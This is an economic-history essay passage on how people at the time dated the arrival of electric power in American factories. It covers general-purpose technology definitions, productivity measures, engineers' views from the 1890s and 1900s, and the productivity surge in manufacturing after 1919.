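# How contemporaries misdated the arrival of electricity, computers and the internet

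## What does it mean to say that a technology has arrived?

Electricity, computers and the internet each spread through most of the economy and changed how people worked. Economic historians have worked hard to date those changes, partly because the people who lived through them so often misjudged the dates. Some contemporaries announced a transformed economy decades before later researchers can find evidence of one, and others denied an effect while it was under way. Part of the trouble is that "arrived" has several meanings, and a technology may arrive in one sense fifty years before it arrives in another.

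An American visitor to the 1900 world's fair in Paris would have spent the evenings surrounded by electric light, but back home electric motors supplied under 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. Warren Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* puts their capacity in 1899 at 475,000 horsepower out of 9.85 million, with steam engines providing about four-fifths of the total. Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* gives a slightly higher motor capacity, 494,000 horsepower out of roughly 11 million. By its figures, nearly two-thirds of that motor capacity ran on current that the factories generated themselves. The visitor had good grounds for thinking that electric light worked and was on sale, but the lighting was no evidence of how factories powered their machines.

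### General-purpose technologies

Economists class electricity as a general-purpose technology. The idea became a research programme after Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg published a paper on such "engines of growth" in 1995. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) restates that paper's criteria as three: the technology spreads to most sectors, gets better over time and so keeps lowering its users' costs, and makes new products and processes easier to invent.

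Jovanovic and Rousseau point out that most technologies do each of these things a little, so for them a general-purpose technology differs from the rest only in degree. They also add a condition about results. In the published version of the chapter, they describe a general-purpose technology as a new method "important enough to have a protracted aggregate impact", meaning a long-lasting effect on the figures for the whole economy.

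Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw leave that condition out. Their 1998 definition, which Crafts (2003) adopts in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, covers a technology that starts with much room for improvement and eventually becomes widespread, with many uses and many complementarities. These complementarities can be economic, where a fall in the price of one thing raises demand for another, or technological, where an advance in one technology makes advances possible elsewhere.

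The same three economists, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, later expanded this into six characteristics:

1. The technology develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies. Engineers use computers to design the chips that go into better computers.
2. It makes possible a range of inventions that are not part of it, as electricity did for the computer.
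3. Some of those inventions change economic, political or social structures.
4. It has no close substitutes, which rules out the felt-tip pen.
5. It has a wide array of applications.
6. It begins in a crude form, often with few uses, and develops from there.

Bekar and colleagues also disagree with Bresnahan and Trajtenberg on smaller points. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg put more weight on productivity and held that a general-purpose technology often supplies one generic function, which they took to be rotary motion in the case of steam. Bekar and colleagues drop the generic function, arguing that many ordinary technologies have one too and that debates over what it is are unproductive. They also count single-use technologies as general-purpose if that use runs through the whole economy, so the printing press, the railway and the three-masted sailing ship qualify.

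The disagreement over productivity is the one that matters for dating, as the laser shows. Shops, hospitals and observatories all use lasers, and many later developments would have been impossible without them, so Bekar and colleagues count the laser as a general-purpose technology. Yet it caused no upheaval in the economic statistics because, they argue, it fitted into existing firms and buildings without much rearrangement. A definition that requires a prolonged effect on the whole economy would therefore exclude the laser.

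Their reason for keeping results out of the definition seems right for this report. If a technology counts only once it has changed the aggregate figures, nobody can ask how long that change took, or whether it had to happen at all. Some economic historians doubt that the category is useful, but the question of timing doesn't depend on it, since we can ask it about electricity alone.

The broader definition makes a technology's starting point less clear. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, and that people can argue about any year in between. In 1945 an engineer used the word "computer" for something very different from the machine of 1960. In their view, any start or end date a researcher picks must be somewhat arbitrary.

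### Two measures of productivity

Claims about a technology's effect on "productivity" usually refer to one of two numbers. One is labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. Suppose a bakery's staff work a total of 80 hours a week and bake 400 loaves, or 5 loaves an hour. If new equipment lets them bake 416 loaves in the same 80 hours, or 5.2 an hour, labour productivity has risen by 4 percent.

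That figure alone leaves open whether the bakery has become better at baking or simply has more machinery. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that growth in labour, capital and other measured inputs does not explain. The standard formula, which Crafts sets out, is:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in hours)

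Suppose the bakery's new equipment raised its capital by 10 percent, output grew by 4 percent, and hours worked did not change. If 30 percent of the bakery's income goes to the owners of capital and 70 percent to the staff, the extra capital accounts for 0.3 × 10 = 3 points of the growth. The remaining 1 point is growth in total factor productivity. It might come from a better oven design, a smarter layout of the room, or an error in the accounts. Economists calculate it as the growth that capital and hours don't explain, so it includes the effect of anything they failed to measure.

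A new technology can raise labour productivity in two ways. Firms can buy a lot of it, which gives workers more equipment per hour of work (economists call this capital deepening), or they can get more output from the workers and equipment they already have. These effects can occur in different decades, so someone who says that a technology "has raised productivity" may be right about one and wrong about the other.

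### Five dates for one technology

The arrival date of a technology is the year in which it is said to have become transformative, and it means little unless we know which measure it is based on. Five measures are in common use. Steam power in Britain, though not one of this report's three cases, shows how much the dates from these measures can differ. *The Extent of Steam Power Diffusion in Britain, 1774–1800* (Kitsikopoulos, 2023) gives the take-off date, and the dates for invention, half-way adoption and productivity come from Crafts.

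| Measure | What happened | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | James Watt patented his improved steam engine | 1769 |
| First sale | Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton put up their first engines for customers | mid-1770s |
| Take-off of adoption | The spread of steam, modest until then, changed radically | 1775–1800 |
| Half-way adoption | Steam drew level with water as a source of power | 1830 |
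| Effect on productivity | Steam's contribution to growth in labour productivity reached its peak | 1850–1875 |

The first and last rows are roughly a century apart. In the journal version of the study, Crafts puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention and finds that steam added little to growth before 1830.

Each row also involves a choice. The invention date depends on which engine one starts from. Thomas Newcomen's engine was already pumping water out of mines in the 1710s, so starting there moves both the invention and the first sale back by about sixty years. Watt's engine was also far less efficient than the engines that eventually mattered. A Newcomen engine burned about 30 pounds of coal for work that a Watt engine did with 12.5, a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century with 5, and an engine of the early twentieth century with 2. Crafts attributes the delay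 to the early engines' heavy use of coal. In the era of low-pressure steam, water power was still cheaper for many users.

Take-off needs a threshold. New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the last users come in. A common formula for the curve is

share of eventual users at time t = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(t − b)))

where b is the year in which adoption reaches half its final level and a sets the speed. With a = 0.1 per year, adoption reaches 1 percent of its final level 46 years before the half-way year, and 10 percent 22 years before it. Two historians with identical data could therefore put the take-off 24 years apart, just because one of them looks for 1 percent and the other for 10.

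Jovanovic and Rousseau date a technology's arrival by a rule fixed in advance. They rank the sectors of the economy by how far each has adopted the technology and start the era when the middle sector reaches 1 percent, which puts the start of the electrical era in 1894. They do not insist that 1 percent is the right figure. Its advantage is that they can apply it to both electricity and information technology.

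Half-way adoption looks like a more solid test, but the date it gives depends on what is measured and where. When steam matched water power in Britain in 1830, the country had about 160,000 horsepower of steam installed, but steam engines made up only about 1.5 percent of its capital stock. Forty years later, mining and cotton textiles still accounted for almost half of all steam power, and farming had hardly any. In the United States, steam did not overtake water until the 1860s. The half-way point also depends on the final level, which nobody knows until adoption levels off, so contemporaries who say a technology is half-way there are partly guessing about the future.

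An effect on productivity is the hardest of the five to date because it has to be calculated. Crafts, for example, estimates the effect of steam engines between 1870 and 1910. At constant prices, a year's use of one horsepower cost about £7.9 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Crafts treats this fall of 1.7 percent a year as growth of total factor productivity in the supply of steam power. Multiplying the saving of £3.9 by the 9.66 million horsepower in use in 1910 gives about £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of that year's national output. Spread over forty years, this is a contribution to productivity growth of only 0.05 percent a year. Crafts makes similar calculations for earlier periods and for railways, and adds the effect of capital deepening.

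Some of the inputs are uncertain. For 1800 to 1830, the evidence is consistent with anything from −0.6 to 1.2 percent a year for the same cost-based measure, and Crafts settles on zero. The estimates also leave out spillovers, the gains that steam brought to other industries without their paying for them. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850 and probably larger afterwards, so including them would strengthen the case for a late date. The evidence seems good enough to place the peak in the third quarter of the century, but not in a particular year.

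### Early calls, late calls and forecasts

Choosing among the five dates can easily make any contemporary look foolish or prescient. Someone who said in 1800 that steam engines were spreading fast across Britain was right. The remark seems premature by half a century if it is compared with the productivity date, but the speaker had said nothing about productivity. A contemporary claim can be compared fairly only with a later dating based on the same measure.

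A judgement of when a technology arrived is early if it puts the arrival before the date that later research gives, and late if it puts the arrival after that date. A Lancashire mill owner who said in 1800 that steam had already raised output per hour across the country would have been early. Late judgements often take the form of a denial that the technology has arrived. An economist who wrote in 1870 that steam had yet to do anything for the nation's productivity would have been late, because the arrival was already well under way.

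Both of these imaginary people were making a dating, a claim that something had or had not happened by the time they spoke. A forecast is a claim that something will happen. If the mill owner had said in 1800 that steam would one day drive most of Britain's mills, that would have been a good forecast, and it would be unfair to count it as an early call, since it contains no mistake about 1800. If the mill owner had added "by 1810", the forecast would have failed on its timing, but that is still a different error from a wrong dating. People who get a dating wrong have misread, or never had, evidence about the present, while people who get a forecast wrong have misjudged events that had not yet occurred. Counting the two together would hide the fact that people can be good at one and bad at the other.

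Most real statements are harder to classify. "Steam is transforming industry" could be either a dating or a forecast, and the best guide is usually the support the speaker gave for it. Figures on engines already at work suggest a dating, while hopes for the next generation of engines suggest a forecast. A writer who announces "the age of steam" without evidence has not made a claim on any of the five measures, so the statement cannot be fairly scored.

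Historians' later dating can also be wrong. In 1981 the economic historian Charles Feinstein estimated that growth in Britain's total factor productivity jumped from 0.2 percent a year before 1800 to 1.3 percent between 1800 and 1830. The newer estimates that Crafts relies on, from 2003, show an average of only 0.3 percent a year from 1780 to 1830. Someone who announced a surge in British productivity in 1830 would have been right according to Feinstein's estimates but too early according to the newer ones.

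## When did people at the time think electricity had transformed industry?

American writers were announcing an age of electricity by the 1880s, when electricity mostly meant telegraphs, telephones and lamps. Park Benjamin's *The Age of Electricity* (1886), written for general readers, gave the telegraph 64 pages, the telephone 53 and the electric motor 30. His claims for motors were modest. He reported that companies in many places were selling electric power from central stations, at about the price of steam for small users, and that in Boston this power ran sewing machines, printing presses, ventilator fans and elevators. He also reported that generating and sending the current wasted 40 to 50 percent of the power.

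Benjamin's forecasts were much larger. He predicted that great central stations would eventually supply electricity "like gas and water" for all purposes, and that electric trains would replace steam locomotives "with every certainty". He expected the switch to electric trains because a locomotive's boiler turned about 3.5 pounds of water into steam for each pound of good coal, while a stationary boiler burning cheap coal screenings managed 9. Even if half the power were lost on the way to the train, the stationary plant would come out ahead, by 4.5 pounds to 3.5. He gave no date for any of this, and on the second page of the book he had written that nobody could predict what further progress would come.

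According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), electric motors in American manufacturing had a capacity of little more than 15,000 horsepower in 1889, and over a quarter of that was in printing and publishing. Together they accounted for only about a quarter of 1 percent of the power that drove machinery. Benjamin did not claim that electricity had changed industry, and a reader who took Benjamin's title to mean that would have been far too early.

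By 1890 he had grown bolder. Review of Reviews' *The Miracles of Electricity* summarised his article for the magazine *Forum*, in which he imagined a camera plate in San Francisco recording an event as it happened in New York, electromagnetic coils driving railway cars at 300 miles an hour, and wallpaper lighting and heating a room. People later sent pictures by wire and ran magnetic trains at that speed, but what he imagined is not evidence about industry in 1890.

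### The fairs of 1893 and 1900

The historian Henry Adams saw dynamos, machines that turn motion into electric current, at the world's fairs in Chicago in 1893 and Paris in 1900. He wrote about them around 1905 in his memoir, *The Education of Henry Adams*, so his remarks are recollections and he may have embellished them.

In the chapter *Chicago (1893)*, Adams recalled that the dynamo had taught him least of the exhibits "because it had barely reached infancy". He added that if it kept improving at the pace of the previous ten years, the result would be "infinite costless energy within a generation". He also calculated from the growth in ocean steamers' power, tonnage and speed that they would reach their limits in 1927. Adams was about right about the state of the dynamo in 1893. His forecast was conditional, and a generation later, in the early 1920s, electricity was cheaper but not free.

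Paris affected Adams more. In *The Dynamo and the Virgin* (1900), he wrote that the dynamo became for him "a symbol of infinity", and that the nearest thing to the revolution of 1900 was the year 310, when Constantine set up the Cross. He thought the gains from the new forces were "incapable of expression in horse-power" and resolved to measure them by their pull on his own mind. His companion at the fair, the physicist Samuel Langley, saw the dynamo as an ingenious channel for heat from a few tons of poor coal, burning in a dirty engine-house that the organisers kept out of sight. Langley's description fitted factories better, since they still ran mostly on steam.

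Most of the electric power that city people could see in those years was also outside the factory. In *Distribution of the Electrical Energy from Niagara Falls* (*Cassier's Magazine*, July 1895), the electrical engineer S. Dana Greene wrote that people did not generally realise how far the change to electric motors had gone. He put the motors at work in New York at 8,000 horsepower or more and those in Brooklyn at about 4,000. Brooklyn had another 25,000 horsepower in motors for electric traction, mostly streetcars, which was about twice the power of all the other motors in the two cities.

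### What the engineers expected

Engineers in the early 1890s were debating whether electric motors could drive factories more cheaply than steam engines. In a steam-driven factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Louis Bell compared the cost of turning those shafts with engines and with motors in a lecture to the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, which *Electrical World* printed in March 1891. Electricity was usually cheaper where a factory needed little power, because small steam engines wasted fuel. Steam was cheaper in large plants, unless the current came from a distant site where power cost little to produce. Bell therefore recommended electricity as "an enormously powerful and convenient means of transferring power". According to Devine, the common view at the time was that the motor would replace the engine and the shafts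 and belts would stay.

In the magazine *Power* in December 1891, the mechanical engineer H. C. Spaulding complained that factory shafts lost a great deal of energy to friction and that all of them had to turn even when few machines were working. He wanted manufacturers to arrange machines in groups, each with its own short shaft and motor. By early 1892 General Electric was doing this at its works in Schenectady, New York, with 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops. Its managers reported that there was no other economical way to distribute power across nearly twelve acres of floor.

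A year later General Electric was using the idea to sell motors. A new textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, asked for bids, and Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske offered large motors to turn the usual line shafts. S. B. Paine of General Electric offered seventeen smaller motors, fixed to the ceiling, each driving its own group of machines. His design would take up no floor space, spread less grime, and avoid the sparks that made other motors dangerous in air full of lint. The owners chose it although it was the most expensive bid.

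From 1895 the discussion turned to output. That year F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, and two co-authors presented a paper on electric power in factories to the American Institute of Electrical Engineers. In the debate afterwards Oberlin Smith, a member, said that whether motors used more power than shafts was "a point of very little importance" next to their other advantages. One speaker looked forward to small electric cranes, which could go anywhere once the overhead shafts were removed. This speaker thought that lifting a piece of work in and out of a machine often took longer than cutting it.

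By 1901 Crocker had reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. He told a technical meeting that output commonly rose by 20 or 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers, and he called this "the most important advantage of all". S. M. Vauclain, who ran the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as the old system. An engineer from Crocker-Wheeler, a motor maker that Crocker had helped to found, said the firm used to promise savings of 20 to 60 percent on coal, but customers then found other savings it had not promised, and these had caused the "tremendous activity" in electrical equipment spreading across the country.

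These people were close to the evidence, but several of them were selling motors. The output figures were manufacturers' own estimates, and manufacturers whose motors had disappointed them had less reason to speak at meetings. Even if the estimates were accurate, electric drive could have had almost no effect on the country as a whole. If 5 percent of industry had electric drive in 1901, and it raised output per worker there by 25 percent, average output per worker across all industry would have been only 1.25 percent higher, and that gain would have built up over several years.

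In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn said he was "perfectly confident" that makers would soon fit individual motors to even very small machines. His colleague F. B. Duncan was more cautious, because machine tools had evolved to work with belts and pulleys. He expected no lasting advance until designers started again "with motor operation alone in view". Another obstacle was that the cheap, simple alternating-current motor could not easily change speed. By 1901 many engineers thought that solving this would bring them much closer to the "ideal workshop", with a motor on every tool.

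Together, the engineers described much of the redesigned factory before 1905. Spaulding described the grouped machines, the speakers of 1895 the clear space overhead, and Duncan the machine built around its motor. They had good reasons, drawn from plants that already existed. But in the statements Devine quotes, nobody gave a year by which most factories would look like this, and Dunn came closest with "soon."

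Factory owners' purchases are evidence of what they thought of electricity. Until about 1910, many considered electric drive but chose steam, according to Tim Harford's BBC article *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, and those who switched were often disappointed by the savings. Harford suggests that owners did not want to scrap equipment that still worked, and perhaps could not see how much else would have to change. By Bell's 1891 calculations, steam could also have been the cheaper choice for a large plant.

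### The 1920s and early 1930s

The choice between group and individual drive was still debated in 1926. F. H. Penney of General Electric wrote that year that it was hard to say which was better without knowing all the conditions in a plant. He thought individual motors seemed to predominate, at least in newly installed equipment.

Economists had meanwhile noticed that factories were producing much more. Rexford Tugwell (1927), then at Columbia University and later an adviser to President Roosevelt, studied the increase in industrial productivity, its general and technical causes, and the barriers that held it back in *Industry's Coming of Age*. The economist W. Jett Lauck (1929), in *The New Industrial Revolution and Wages*, counted only four recent general studies in book form, including Tugwell's, and wrote that the revolution was so recent that he had to rely mainly on periodicals.

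The observers in Lauck's book saw that industry had become much more efficient, but they had not agreed on the cause. One statement described "an unparalleled growth of our industrial and commercial efficiency" over the past decade, beyond anything population growth could explain. A speaker whom Lauck quotes from Tugwell's book credited better-educated workers, unions that did not restrict output, and some 600 industrial research laboratories, most of them less than ten years old. Another passage that Lauck reprinted added scientific management, with its better routing of materials and less waste, along with wider general education, the modern equipment that firms had installed during the war, and prohibition.

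In *The Stock Market Crash – and After* (1930), the Yale economist Irving Fisher wrote that until about twenty years earlier, people could get cheap power only where they burned fuel or had falling water, so farms and small towns went without. "Then came mobile electric transmission." He linked it with faster transport by rail and car, and thought the new supply of power was speeding up every business transaction. His account puts the change at around 1910, judged by who could get power rather than by what they produced with it.

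The best statistical account came from a government-sponsored inquiry, *Recent Economic Changes in the United States*. In its chapter on factories, *Technical Changes in Manufacturing Industries*, Alford (1929) calculated that output per wage earner rose by 4.7 percent from 1899 to 1919 and by 53.5 percent in the next eight years. He concluded that something significant must have changed "at or just preceding the critical time, 1919–20". He published this date while the effect was still under way.

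Alford exaggerated the contrast because he counted workers rather than hours, and the average working week shortened from 51.5 hours in 1914 to 48.2 in 1926. Later figures, which Devine reproduces, show output per hour rising 28 percent from 1899 to 1919 and 72 percent over the next ten years. By that measure, growth still sped up sharply after 1919, but the earlier years look less stagnant.

To explain the rise in productivity, Alford looked for things that had increased sharply since 1919 and chose power, buildings and machinery for further study. He noted that firms nationwide had contracted for about 616 million square feet of new factory floor from 1918 to 1920, and that this space was in use when productivity turned upwards in 1921. This is close to the explanation historians later preferred, that electricity raised productivity once firms had new buildings suited to it. But Alford's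 power series combined steam and electric horsepower, and it rose in nearly a straight line from 1899. He could not have seen from that series alone that factories had changed how they used power.

In *Mechanization in Industry* (1934), Harry Jerome reported from surveys of American factories that firms had widely cut the cost of handling materials by rearranging their machines in sequence, so that work no longer travelled back and forth. David and Wright draw on these surveys in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003) and credit individual electric motors with making such layouts possible. They also point out that some of the new handling equipment did not depend on electricity, so Jerome's findings could have more than one explanation.

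### Why nobody could look it up

In 1900 and 1920 there was no national productivity series that could show whether electricity had raised the nation's productivity. Crocker's manufacturers knew about their own plants. Alford had to assemble his manufacturing figures, mostly from a census that the government took every five years up to 1919 and every two years after that. His data on buildings and machinery stopped at 1922. In a footnote he asked that future censuses report the total hours people worked in a year, which he thought would be "far more significant and valuable" than weekly averages.

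Because of the gaps between censuses, the break in productivity only became visible with the 1923 census, so nobody could have made a well-founded judgement about it before the middle of the decade. Taking 1899 as 100, Alford's index of output per worker stood at 110 in 1909, 104 in 1919 and 107 in 1921, a depression year, then jumped to 132 in 1923. A careful economist looking at the 1921 figure would have concluded that output per worker in American factories was slightly lower than twelve years before.

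For the economy as a whole, rather than manufacturing alone, a plain statement of the break came only after John Kendrick produced his estimates at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research institute. Solomon Fabricant used them in *Fluctuations in the Rate of Productivity Increase* (1959), where he wrote that a "distinct change in trend" had appeared some time after the First World War. Output per hour in the private economy grew by 2.0 percent a year from 1889 to 1919 and by 2.6 percent from 1919 to 1957. Output per unit of labour and capital combined grew by 1.3 percent a year in the first period and 2.1 percent in the second. Fabricant's account became the introduction to Kendrick's *Productivity Trends in the United States* (1961), which is the version David and Wright quote.

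Simon Kuznets and Moses Abramovitz had compiled similar national figures a little earlier, and Fabricant saw long waves in the growth rate in their data as well as in Kendrick's. He was fairly sure of the break, but he had set the boundary at 1919 "rather arbitrarily" and accepted that a reader could see a gradual acceleration in the chart instead, though he thought this fitted the facts less well. He did not suggest a cause in that chapter. Forty years after the change, economists had a date for it across the whole economy, but its link with electricity was still a separate question.

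### Sorting the statements

The table sets the main claims against the measure that suits each of them.

| Who and when | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin, 1886 | Central stations will supply power for all purposes | Forecast without a date; largely right |
| Spaulding, 1891 | Machines should run in groups, each with its own motor | Advice; many factories followed it up to the First World War |
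| Adams on 1893 | Free energy within a generation, if progress continues | Conditional forecast; wrong |
| Greene, 1895 | Motors have spread further than people realise | Dating of adoption; right |
| Adams on 1900 | A break in history like that of 310 | No measure, so no fair score |
| Crocker, 1901 | Electric drive raises output by 20 to 30 percent | Dating for single plants; an early call if applied to all industry |
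| Dunn, 1904 | Even small machines will soon have their own motors | Forecast; right, but "soon" meant the 1920s |
| Alford, 1929 | Output per worker broke upwards around 1919 | Dating of productivity in manufacturing; right |
| Fisher, 1930 | Cheap transmitted power came about 1910 | Dating of supply; at most a few years early |

Greene's verdict depends on Jovanovic and Rousseau's date of 1894 for the start of the electrical era. A fair comparison for Fisher is the date when electric utilities' generating capacity overtook that of all other industrial establishments combined, which Devine puts at about 1914.

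Clear early claims that electricity had transformed industry are rarer than the period's reputation suggests. The best candidates are titles. General Electric (1907) ran an article in its magazine called "The Ubiquity of the Electric Motor" when motors supplied less than a quarter of the power in American factories, and Dyer and Martin (1910) opened *Edison: His Life and Inventions* with a chapter called "The Age of Electricity". But "ubiquity" may have meant only that motors were used in many kinds of places, and "age" doesn't specify how widely electricity was used. Such phrases probably left readers believing that industry had already changed, but it is hard to show that any particular writer said so.

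There are even fewer named examples of people who recognized the change late. Dunn recalled in 1904 that, not long before, many had hesitated to say definitely that motor drive had come to stay. He did not name them, but if they still doubted it around 1900, they were late to recognize that adoption had taken off. None of the 1920s writers quoted here denied that productivity had surged.

Devine's sample probably makes informed opinion look better than it was. He drew on the engineers of the time to learn why factories changed, so the most useful ones were those who had understood the change. An engineer who wrote in 1895 that motors were a passing fashion, or that they had already remade American industry, would have been much less useful to him. We also can't use the sample to estimate what share of engineers, let alone factory owners, agreed with Spaulding or Duncan.

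## When do economic historians now date the effect of electrification?

Most economic historians date electricity's main effect on productivity in American factories to the 1920s, about forty years after manufacturers first ran machinery from electric motors. They explain the delay partly by the way power reached the machines. Devine describes four systems for delivering that power, which manufacturers adopted roughly in order between the 1880s and the 1920s.

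### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Under direct drive, the oldest system, a steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter countershafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. In taller buildings, belts also ran up through holes in the ceilings, through which fire could spread. By the estimates Devine collected, turning the shafting used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A broken line shaft stopped a whole room of machines, and a broken engine stopped the whole factory.

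The first electric system, electric line shaft drive, replaced the engine with a motor and changed nothing else. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the owners installed motors in the basement beside the old engines. One motor drove 1,200 looms, still in their old rows, through the existing shafts and belts. The current came from a dam upriver, which gave the mill access to cheap water power from a distance.

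Group drive replaced the long shafts with short ones, each with its own motor, so that a manager could run one department at night without turning the shafts in the rest of the plant. It typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal, but this cut total costs by less than 1 percent, because fuel usually made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product. The other gains were probably larger. Manufacturers could put departments in separate fireproof rooms, which lowered many firms' insurance premiums, and a breakdown stopped only one group of machines. They could also put up buildings of new shapes. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Middletown, Connecticut, with shops in six wings at right angles to the main building, where belts from a central shaft would have been very awkward.

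However, machines in a group still had to stand along a shaft, and a group ran most efficiently if its machines worked at similar speeds and with steady loads. That limited how far a manager could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

Unit drive gave each machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. It saved power, sometimes almost doubling the overall efficiency from engine to machine, but often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet its machine's maximum load. A group motor only had to meet the group's average load, plus a margin, since the machines rarely all worked hard at once. Unit drive usually cost somewhat more to install. But driving the machinery accounted for less than a tenth of production costs, and probably nearer a twentieth, so neither the power saved nor the extra expense on motors had much effect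 on the choice between the two systems.

The gain for manufacturers was higher output. They could set machines in the order in which work passed through them, run cranes overhead, and change a machine's speed without stopping to shift a belt. A growing firm could add a department without rehanging shafts or halting production. The Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without adding floor area, because it could now use space that the old layout had made awkward.

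Single-storey plants depended mainly on giving each machine its own motor. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002) explain in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* that while shafts carried the power, stacking the floors kept every machine close to the engine but required a building strong enough to hold heavy machinery upstairs. Wires could carry power across a long floor with little loss. Once the roof no longer had to support shafts and pulleys, a firm could put up a light building on one level and lay it out for the flow of materials. The division between single motors and group drive was less sharp in practice. David and Wright mention that Ford's Highland Park plant, where the moving assembly line matured just before the First World War, used both.

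Electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity that drove American factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. These figures include all motors, whether they drove one machine or many. Nobody collected comprehensive data on which of the four systems factories used, so Devine had to infer that unit drive became the most common only after the war. He based this on engineers' continuing arguments over group drive, the late spread of power from electric utilities, and the slow redesign of machine tools. A 1928 textbook still described building motors into machine tools as a trend.

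The percentages may also slightly overstate the use of electricity in the 1920s. A factory that replaced group motors with a separate motor for each machine could report several times the horsepower while doing the same work, so some of the rise from 53 to 78 percent probably reflects more spare capacity.

### The surge after 1919

David and Wright, building on Kendrick's estimates, found that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before 1919, and by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

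Output per hour had also been rising before 1919. In the indexes that Devine reprints from Kendrick, it rose by 47 percent between 1889 and 1919, but output per unit of capital fell by 37 percent. Manufacturers were getting more from each hour of work largely by using much more plant and equipment, and total factor productivity subtracts the contribution of that capital. In the 1920s they no longer needed such large increases in capital. Output rose by 64 percent between 1919 and 1929, while hours worked fell by 5 percent and capital grew by only 8 percent.

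A postwar boom could produce figures like these for a few years without any lasting change. David and Wright therefore fitted trend lines to labour productivity, the only measure for which they had annual data. Trend growth was 1.5 percent a year for 1899 to 1914 and 5.1 percent for 1919 to 1929. A trend fitted to a single decade cannot rule out a long boom, but it makes a brief rebound an unlikely explanation.

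David and Wright also asked whether a few fast-growing industries had pulled up the average. The economist Arnold Harberger had distinguished "yeast" growth, which raises productivity evenly across industries, from "mushroom" growth, which appears in scattered places for unrelated reasons. He found the mushroom pattern in the American economy of the 1970s and 1980s, but David and Wright found the yeast pattern in the 1920s. Growth in total factor productivity sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. The exception, transport equipment, had done so well in the previous decade that it had little room to accelerate. The cause was therefore probably something that most manufacturers shared. Electricity fits, although it was not the only thing they had in common.

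### How much of it came from motors?

The best-known attempt to date the effect is *The Dynamo & the Computer*, by the economic historian Paul David (1990). David found that about half of the five-point acceleration in manufacturing's total factor productivity growth was associated with the growth of secondary motors, which drove machinery on the factory floor. He compared the change in each industry's productivity growth between the 1910s and the 1920s with the growth in its motor capacity. Productivity growth tended to increase more in industries that had added motors faster.

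An example with invented numbers shows how that comparison leads to "half." Suppose that industries whose motor capacity grew 10 points a year faster than others' also accelerated by 2 points more. If motor capacity in manufacturing as a whole grew by 12.5 percent a year, the same ratio would predict an acceleration of 2.5 points, or half of the 5 that actually occurred. The rest would be acceleration that industries shared regardless of how many motors they bought, plus variation specific to each industry.

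The result is a correlation, and causation could partly run the other way. Industries that were growing more productive for other reasons had more money for new plants, and a new plant in the 1920s came with motors. There is also some doubt about what the measure covers. David's later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), treated secondary motors as a stand-in for unit drive, but Ristuccia and Solomou define them as motors that ran on current generated inside the factory. On that definition, the figures would leave out motors running on purchased current, which manufacturers were increasingly turning to.

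Crocker's reports from manufacturers, collected by 1901, offer a rough check. The manufacturers often found that output had risen by 20 or 30 percent, and sometimes more. If every factory in the country had switched between 1919 and 1929 and gained 30 percent, total factor productivity would have grown by about 2.7 percent a year, which is close to David's half. But many factories had switched before 1919, and others still had not by 1929. Half therefore looks like a generous estimate, unless new single-storey plants gained much more than Crocker's manufacturers had by converting old ones. They may well have, since Crocker's figures assumed no change in floor space or machinery.

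### Dearer labour and cheaper current

David did not think motors fully explained the surge. He and Wright argued that it came from the last stage of electrification and a sharp rise in the price of labour, two developments with largely separate histories that happened to coincide in the 1920s.

More than a million immigrants a year had come from Europe in the decade before 1914. The war stopped most of them, and Congress kept numbers down with laws in the early 1920s. After 1920, industrial workers' real hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think that electrified plants made carefully chosen, long-staying workers more valuable, because one careless person could disrupt a fast, continuous flow of materials. Individual motors also gave workers more room to specialise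 and use their judgement.

David and Wright found that industries with faster growth in output per hour also tended to have faster growth in output per unit of capital. If higher wages had been the main cause, firms would have replaced workers with machines, and output per unit of capital would have grown slowly or fallen in those industries. Capital per unit of output rose in all 17 major industry groups between 1899 and 1909, and rose again in 12 of them between 1909 and 1919. In the 1920s it fell in all but two. It fell more where electrification had gone further, and this link grew stronger over the decade. This is probably the most persuasive evidence for electricity's role, since higher wages do not explain why firms needed less capital.

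Cheap power from utilities was the other condition, and it explains much of the timing. According to David's later paper, the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3 percent a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8 percent a year over the next decade and by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. Factories bought the current for 36 percent of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57 percent in 1919. Steam turbines had made large power stations much cheaper to run. Utilities had also largely moved from the control of town governments to that of state regulators, which made it easier to raise money for regional networks.

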